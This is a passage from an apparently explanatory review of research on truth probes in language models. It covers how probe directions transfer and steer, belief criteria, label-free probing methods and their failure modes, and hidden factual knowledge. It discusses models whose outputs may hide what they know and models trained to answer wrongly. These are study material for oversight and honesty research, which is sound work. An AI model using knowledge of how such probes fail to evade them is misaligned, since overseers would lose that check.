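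Transfer fell more sharply. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 reached an AUC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. So the activations carried usable information about the correct count, but not along the direction that worked for two cities. Probes trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation sums, but a probe trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2. In these tests, the number of steps seems to matter more for transfer than the subject.

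The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length. They also did not look at the models' own answers. If Llama-3.1-8B can't count the German cities when asked, prompting would do no better than the probe on F4.

In the experiments so far, the model read a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Differently worded questions gave directions that were close to each other. The questions also improved some transfers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation sums, and probes trained on two-operation sums went from weak transfer to 0.96. The hardest tasks did not benefit. Under this wording, a probe trained on three-operation sums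 scored only 0.59 even on its own task. In the Gemma models, by contrast, transfer improved mainly from counting tasks to simple facts.

Two control prompts of the same length, "Read the following sentence" and a nonsense phrase, moved the directions less and did not improve transfer. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference. But when Poulis and colleagues kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the directions were nearly the same as for bare statements.

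This may be because the word "Answer" makes the model compute whether the statement is true, and the probe then reads the result. That would make the probe more consistent, but also tie it more closely to the model's output. A researcher looking for knowledge that does not appear in the model's output may prefer the bare statement, even though probes on it transfer less well.

### Other kinds of truth, other kinds of text

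Poulis and colleagues' review of related work describes other limits on transfer. *The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* (Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer depends on the type of truth, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao and colleagues, 2025) found strong transfer across simple logical transformations but weaker transfer to question sets such as TriviaQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the number of steps explains part of that gap, but the question sets also differ in subject and are more ambiguous, so the cause is still uncertain.

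Schouten and colleagues (2025) showed that a premise placed before a statement can change a probe's score for that statement. The change isn't necessarily an error, since a reader would also judge the next sentence differently after "In this story, Paris is the capital of Spain". But because the score can vary with context, it isn't a fixed record of what the model knows, and researchers have to decide whether "true" means true in the world or true given the text.

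In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues altered the statements themselves and found probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. They measured how unfamiliar an altered statement was mainly by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. They chose the best of six layers on the original statements and kept that layer for the altered versions. This is realistic, since a user would not know in advance how a text will be altered. But because transfer varies so much between layers, some of the fragility may be specific to the chosen layer rather than true of the whole model.

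Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, studied answers to questions instead of statements. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and they averaged these differences to get a direction. They did this for science questions (ARC), high-school biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer falsely. In two of three small models, the three directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities between −0.15 and 0.15, while in the third they partly lined up. The science direction worked on other MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

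Armstrong and colleagues also computed a direction that contrasts right answers with no answer. It varied much less from one question to the next than the direction that contrasts right answers with wrong ones, but it mostly captured the presence of an answer. In Gemma-2-2B, it picked the right answer 27.6% of the time, against 66.5% for the right-versus-wrong direction.

Estimation noise pushes cosine similarities between directions towards zero, so two directions estimated from fifty examples each will look less alike than they are. Logistic regression weights also depend on everything else that varies in the training data, so two probes can detect the same property with quite different weights. A failed transfer is therefore better evidence that a direction is local than a small cosine is. The obvious remedy for poor transfer is to train on more varied data, and Poulis and colleagues cite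 Liu and colleagues (2024), who improved transfer by training on more than 40 datasets.

### From reading to using

Even a probe that transferred perfectly would not show that the model uses the property. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Two groups of inputs may be perfectly separable at one layer, but the next layer can multiply the difference between them by zero, or apply a negative bias so large that every unit outputs zero for both groups. The probe at the earlier layer would be just as accurate, even though the network's output would not depend on the property.

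To test whether the model uses a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect its answer. They gave the model two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". In a separate run they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and token position at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Three groups of activations had a strong effect. They were at the name of the city, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The second group is the interesting one because its activations could hold a judgement of the whole statement.

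They then added a probe's direction to that group of activations while the model judged a false Spanish translation, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled the direction so that, to the probe, the average false statement would become the average true one. The effect is

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If D is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises it to 0.45 for false ones, the effect is 0.85. Zero means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as it treats true ones. For steering true statements towards false, the roles are reversed.

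| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
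| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can thus almost completely reverse a model's true/false judgments about Spanish words, which is good evidence that those judgments depend on something the two tasks share. It is less clear whether that shared element is truth. The direction learned from likely text had an effect of 0.70, even though its probe is poor at separating true statements from false ones. The Spanish translations are again a lenient test, since almost all the true ones are also likely. Steering on negated translations would have distinguished truth from likelihood.

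Across the training sets of true and false statements, the difference of means beat both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (a method that finds a direction without labels) in 14 of 16 intervention comparisons, although all three classified the translations about equally well. Part of this lead may come from the scaling. To satisfy the condition on the probe's score, the logistic direction must be scaled to the length of the difference of means times the cosine of the angle between them, so at a cosine of 0.3 the push is only 0.3 times as long. A fair comparison has to control for the length of the push.

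### Reading and steering favour different directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison. They used a family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the two class means, Σ measures how much the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w is simply the difference of means. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for other reasons.

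The best probe tilts away from the difference of means because it gives noisy coordinates less weight. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and true and false statements differ by an average of 1 in each, so Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, perhaps because it also depends on the topic, and the second has a variance of 0.25. A probe with weights (1, 1) separates the class averages by 2, but its scores have a standard deviation of √4.25, or about 2.06. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its AUC is 0.75. Setting λ to zero gives weights of (0.25, 4) and raises the AUC to 0.93.

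Noise does not affect steering in the same way as probing. If later layers respond equally to both coordinates, the best push is along (1, 1). A push of the same length along (0.25, 4), the better probe direction, has only 75% as much effect because most of it goes into one coordinate. Both directions come from the same representation of truth.

In real models, Σ has thousands of rows, and researchers have to estimate it from fewer examples than it has dimensions, so some regularization helps the probe. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, here the average variance per dimension. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA questions, and on sentiment, using Yelp reviews. To measure steering towards truthfulness, they recorded the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. They adjusted the pushes so that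 every push changed the models' next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest for λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means in the main runs, where the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review and the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. But when the probe's input was the steering prompt itself, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

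Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in all three models for both concepts, for 60 cases in total. In 59 of them, steering favoured directions nearer the difference of means. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the difference of means did not steer at all. The rule allowed the ranges of near-best directions to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not overlap.

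A simple calculation reproduces much of the pattern by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of a steering vector that lies along the difference of means. At λ = τ, it predicts an effect on truthfulness 33% to 38% as large as that of the difference of means. The measured values were 21% for Llama, 25% for Qwen and 64% for Gemma. The prediction follows the shape of the curve in all three models but is too low for Gemma, whose difference of means has a large component that neither helps separate true from false statements nor changes behaviour.

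Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, and training a logistic probe can give a different direction when the data have more dimensions than examples. They also estimated and tested the truthfulness directions on the same dataset, though on separate questions. Subject to those limits, failed steering with a probe's weights does not by itself show that the probe misread the model. The researcher should also try steering with the difference of means, including when steering a model's choices between tasks.

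A direction can change a model's answers even if it is a poor probe. Gemma's difference of means for truthfulness had an AUC of only 0.596, but pushing along it still changed the answers. Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently across attempts, the share that turned into abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. As a control, random pushes with the same side effect added 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of these answers change under any disturbance. Among wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, the targeted push added only 2 to 5 points.

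### When a direction would count as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a representation of belief. The representation should be accurate on matters one would expect the model to know. It should be coherent, so that its readings for a statement, the statement's negation and its combinations with other statements are consistent. It should be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

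On simple facts, truth directions in the middle and later layers classify statements accurately. They also rank negations and conjunctions correctly, which early layers do not, but ranking is a weak test of coherence. Coherent probabilities for a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A probe could give "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.6 and still have a perfect AUC on plain and negated statements separately.

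The evidence is worst on uniformity. A direction that works for statements about two cities fails for statements about five, and one that works for science questions fails on common misconceptions. Defenders can reply that people are not uniform either, since someone may know where every city is and still miscount them. This is fair for the hard tasks, where the model may have no belief to read. It doesn't apply to F4, because a new probe trained on that task reads the answer moderately well along a different direction.

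Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that some direction related to truth affects a model's verdicts. The best probe's weights may not match that direction, so a representation could meet the criterion of use even if steering with the probe fails. The evidence still lacks an intervention on statements that are true but unlikely. If adding a direction made a model accept false negations as readily as it accepts false translations, likelihood would no longer be a good explanation.

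## Probes trained without labels

The truth directions in the last section came from statements that anyone could check. Labels are less reliable on the questions where a probe would be most useful, such as whether a long proof is correct or a plan has a hidden side effect. If people label persuasive but wrong answers as true, a supervised probe may learn to predict what people would conclude, like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) add in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that researchers have no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what they think it knows.

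Label-free probes rely on the hypothesis, stated in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), that a model may have internal features that track the truth even though its outputs are optimized for what an evaluator can observe. To find such a feature without labels, researchers need a property that distinguishes truth from everything else in the activations. They usually use the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

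### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a training method. They write each yes-no question as a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "first" and "second" for which of two texts is better.

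As Maiya and colleagues did later, they centre the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". They then fit a linear probe with a sigmoid, which gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" version is true. With no labels to fit, they choose the weights that minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

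L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Here are the losses for a single question under five possible probes:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
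|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the top row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is yes. The bottom row has the same loss but gives 0.15, so the answer is no.

The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This uses the test labels to make only one choice for the whole set, but it still inflates the score slightly. On 400 test questions, answers from coin flips would average about 52% accuracy under this rule.

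They also describe a way to fix the sign without labels, in principle. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be false, so the statement that both are true is also false. The side where the probe puts these conjunctions is therefore the "false" side. This works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions.

### The principal-component version

A simpler method replaces the losses with principal component analysis. For each question, the researcher subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. The first principal component is the direction along which these differences vary most, and the sign of each difference's projection onto it gives the answer.

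Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why that direction might be truth by breaking the activations into features. In simplified form,

activation("Yes") = s + y + τk

activation("No") = s + n − τk,

where s is everything the two prompts share. The syntactic features y and n come from ending in "Yes" or "No", and k is the knowledge feature. The sign τ is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Centring removes y and n, because they are the same for every question, and taking the difference removes s. What remains is

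difference = 2(τ − τ̄)k,

where τ̄ is the average of τ over the dataset. If half the answers are yes, τ̄ is zero and the differences are 2k and −2k, so only truth varies. If all the answers are yes, the difference is zero for every question, because centring has removed truth along with the final word.

The same paper shows why the two methods tend to find similar directions. Let X and Y be the positions of the centred "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Both average zero, so

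Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The squared terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So a direction with high variance tends to have a low loss, whatever it represents.

### The gain over prompting in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They averaged their results over about nine wordings per dataset. Their main baseline was a zero-shot prompt with the cutoff set so that half the answers fell on each side, similar to the median cutoff Villuri and colleagues used later.

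| Model | Calibrated prompt | Contrast-consistent search | Principal component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. On T0, prompting scored 90.5% and contrast-consistent search scored 77.6%.

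The average gain of 4 points comes mostly from T5, and over the other four models it is less than 2 points. Prompting averaged 62.8% accuracy without calibration, so calibrating the cutoff closed about half of its gap to the probe. Training the probe with labels raised its accuracy by another 12.5 points. The label-free probe depended less on the wording of the prompt than calibrated prompting did, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points against 6.1.

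These models were much worse at answering questions than current ones, so the size of the gain is mainly of historical interest. The results are more interesting when the prompt made the model's answers unreliable. Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before the real question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

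There is only weak evidence that UnifiedQA knew the answers and was imitating the nonsense. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and most of the other models' answers were barely less accurate after the nonsense, so UnifiedQA may have done worse simply because the text was unfamiliar. The probe also remained accurate only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as large a drop as for the model's own answers.

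In another test, Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and gave it product reviews with no words missing. There was no obvious reason for its output scores to reflect sentiment, but they still gave 71.6% accuracy after calibration. Contrast-consistent search on the activations reached 93.7%. The activations therefore held sentiment in a usable form that the output did not, though nobody would normally question such a model this way. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie. Other researchers later approximated that case by training models to give wrong answers.

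### Any feature can satisfy the losses

Farquhar and colleagues object that consistency and confidence do not single out truth. Take any property h of a question that is either 0 or 1, for instance whether the question has an odd number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

No probe can have a lower loss, and yet this one answers every question according to its number of letters.

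A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe and choose any set of answers at all. Wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen answer, replace both of its probabilities by one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same loss as the old one. (The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original favours probabilities near 0 over probabilities near 1.)

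Both proofs show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can compute these properties from the activations or that training would find one that does. For example, the number of letters in a question may not correspond to any direction in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and ran experiments to test which features the methods pick up in practice.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without the extra words, label-free probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla classified the reviews' sentiment well. With them, accuracy fell to about 50%. The principal-component probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their starting weights. A probe trained with labels still worked,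 so the model's activations still contained information about sentiment.

A more realistic version replaced the random word with a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The label-free probes predicted her opinion. In another experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text, but worked examples showed that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search runs then gave her wrong answer about companies, but did relatively well on other topics. The principal-component method mostly gave the correct answer.

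The effect varied between models. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes reliably tracked it. It is unclear whether any of these probes detected an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when Alice states her view, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used.

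Farquhar and colleagues' deeper worry is about simulated beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns has argued elsewhere that there may be few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, in which case even a better consistency condition could leave researchers with a long list of candidates and no labels to choose between them.

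### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues suggest that "Banana" affects the probe because a model may represent a combination, such as "Yes" together with "Banana", along its own direction. Both prompts in a pair end with "Banana", so taking the difference should cancel the effect of the word alone. The combination differs between the two prompts, so it remains after the subtraction. Centring over the whole dataset removes only the combination's average.

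Suppose truth moves the difference by +2 or −2 along one axis, and the random word moves it by +3 or −3 along another. If both are balanced, the variances are 4 and 9, so the first principal component tracks the random word.

The proposed remedy, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair. In the decomposition above, τk cancels, so the average contains what the prompts share but not which answer is right. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, ideally putting all the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. Within each group, the researcher centres the "Yes" and "No" activations separately. The effect of the random word is constant within a group, so centring removes it and leaves the ±2 from truth.

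On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues obtained these accuracies on film reviews:

| Distractor and method | Usual centring | Centring within clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

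This deals well with the problem shown by the inserted distractors, though the probes remain well below the one trained with labels. The proof still applies, because the losses are unchanged and an arbitrary feature can still satisfy them. The paper also stresses that the method does not separate a model's knowledge from a character's. On a set of true and false claims, prompts that introduced a careful "Professor Smith" raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 0.66 to 0.76 with the usual centring and from 0.65 to 0.76 with clusters. A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose between prompts with and without the professor.

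### Checking a probe against negations

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test whether a label-free probe is coherent instead of trying to improve it. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, often by adding or removing "not", and append "Yes" and "No" to both. The probe then gives four probabilities: a⁺ and a⁻ for the safe statement, b⁺ and b⁻ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is

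CI = a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻,

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For a probe that gives 0.92 and 0.08 to the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 to the harmful one, it is 0.17.

A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other:

PC = ½[(a⁺ − b⁻)² + (a⁻ − b⁺)²] × sign(a⁺ − b⁺) × sign(b⁻ − a⁻).

Values just above zero are good, and a negative value means that the preferred statement changes with the suffix. The example gives 0.001.

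These measures can expose some distractors. If a statement and its negation both end in "Banana", a probe that detects only that word might give 0.9 and 0.1 to each, for a contradiction index of 0.82. But the measures can't determine the sign of a direction, because a probe that consistently ranks the harmful statements higher scores almost as well (0.20 and 0.003 in one of the paper's examples). They also can't rule out that the probe is reading the opinions of a simulated character, if those opinions are coherent.

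Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models and included a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this replacement changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. The corresponding differences between their two sets of meaningful pairs were 0.030 and 0.073. The probes therefore responded to more than the presence of an extra word.

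However, these measures are hard to interpret without accuracy, which requires labels to compute. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input has a polar consistency of zero and a contradiction index of 0.5. The larger models separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy at a median contradiction index of 0.41, which is not much lower.

### Prompting without labels

Researchers can also use consistency without reading any activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that needs no human labels. It searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper reports that this method matches or exceeds human supervision on a variety of tasks. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a related method that takes less compute, has the model label some examples, adds them to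 the prompt as worked examples, and repeats.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared bootstrapped and zero-shot prompting with both label-free probes on Llama 3.1 models. They deliberately chose data on which such methods might fail, and none of the methods was reliable.

When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a professor's answer, chosen at random from two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent. Cluster normalization did not help appreciably on the problems that mentioned the professor, so its success on film reviews may not carry over to other tasks.

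Another dataset contained politicians' statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The exceptions were combinations of many principal-component probes. Prompting failed in this way too, so Farquhar and colleagues' objection, usually taken as a problem for label-free probes, gives little reason here to prefer either prompting or those probes. Prompting might do better if the models reasoned in text before answering, which they did not do in this test.

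Unbalanced training data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues found that both label-free probes did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but when trained only on incorrect ones, they did as well as on balanced data or better. The decomposition does not fully explain this difference, because it predicts that centring should remove the truth signal in both cases.

The imbalance matters in practice because people often want to detect rare events. In one task, the methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. No label-free method exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. When people can't label the hard cases,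 training on labeled easy cases may work better than training without labels.

Canavan and colleagues used some labels even to get these label-free scores. They chose the sign of each direction by its AUC and took the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on the unmodified maths problems. Someone using the method on questions nobody can check couldn't make either choice this way, and would have no labelled test set to check whether the probe was tracking political leaning instead of truth.

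## Head-to-head comparisons on facts, reasoning and classification

The label-free probes in the last section rarely beat a good prompt by much, but probes trained with labels often do. Their leads are the main evidence for the claim that language models contain information their answers don't show. These leads in accuracy range from almost nothing on exam science questions to 38 points on sorting user requests, and in some cases prompting is much more accurate. The result depends largely on what the prompt lets the model do and what the probe learns from the labels.

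### Measuring hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the most careful of these comparisons. They first needed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a model's output and to its activations. A single answer is a poor test, because it can change with the wording of the question or the way the model picks its tokens. They therefore collect many plausible answers to a question, right and wrong, and give each one a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is

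K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, but the experiments used only one. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output, by more than chance would explain.

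Gekhman and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
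| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By likelihood, "Volvo" scores higher than three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1.

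The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so as a true/false classifier it would reject both correct answers. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the answers to one question. An AUC computed over a whole dataset also depends on order, but it compares answers to different questions, so scores that are higher for questions that are easy for the model can raise the AUC but not K.

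A misplaced cutoff can't explain a gap in K either, so the kind of correction that closed most of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' logic task wouldn't narrow this one.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. They drew the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and usually have one right answer.

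For every question, the researchers recorded the model's greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled 1,000 more answers at random. For the 64% of questions where none of these matched the database's answer, they added that answer to the set. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family then judged which answers were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. Simple text matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because models often phrase them differently from the database.

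The probe was compared with three scores from the model's output: the answer's likelihood (the product of its token probabilities), that likelihood adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), from a prompt without worked examples. Asking for a confidence score in words did poorly in early tests.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral if the models count equally. These percentages are relative, so a 40% gap could mean a K of 0.7 for the probe and 0.5 for the best output score.

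P(True) was the best output score in every combination. It did especially well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small. If the study had used only likelihoods, that gap would have looked much larger, even though only the way of questioning the model would have changed.

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and no study can test them all. Kadavath and colleagues' version of P(True), which also shows the model several of its own attempts, might narrow the gap. The study tried only one kind of probe, and a better one might widen the gap.

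### Correct answers that the model never gave

For 56% of the questions, all of the model's answers were wrong. In some of these cases, which make up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer, added from the database, above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Luck can't explain this result. The spouse questions alone produced about 315,000 labelled answers across the three models, or more than 200 per question. A random ranking of 200 candidates would put the correct one first only 0.5% of the time.

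Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and practically never generate it. They also tested whether a probe can improve the model's answers by choosing among the 1,000 samples:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer, no sampling | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
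| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improves on the greedy answer by 12% in relative terms, but by only 2.5 percentage points, and it beats choosing by likelihood by only 1.4 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best output score on the ranking test, so the probe's lead over the best prompt could be even smaller. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues (2024) had already used a probe to choose among 30 answers.

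The gains also don't follow the size of the hidden-knowledge gap. Gemma had the largest gap but improved by only 1 point, from 22.7% to 23.7%, whereas Llama had the smallest and improved by 3.3 points. This is possible because K counts every pair of answers, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. A probe can rank many correct answers above most of the wrong ones and still rank a wrong answer first.

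### What 2,000 training questions could teach the probe

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe, a logistic regression, on 500 questions from each of the same four relations. They used only questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and took the greedy answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled 200 answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and picked a wrong one. They used nearly 200 other questions to choose the layer.

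The probe was trained on questions the model could answer, each paired with one correct and one wrong answer, so the probe had to learn something that differs between the answers. If the correct examples had come mostly from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to tell those two kinds of question apart instead.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the test facts during training. The researchers removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in one set was an answer in the other. The same record company could still be the correct answer in both sets, so the probe could have learned that some companies are correct more often than others. But this would help less with questions about spouses, who rarely recur, and the probe led on those too.

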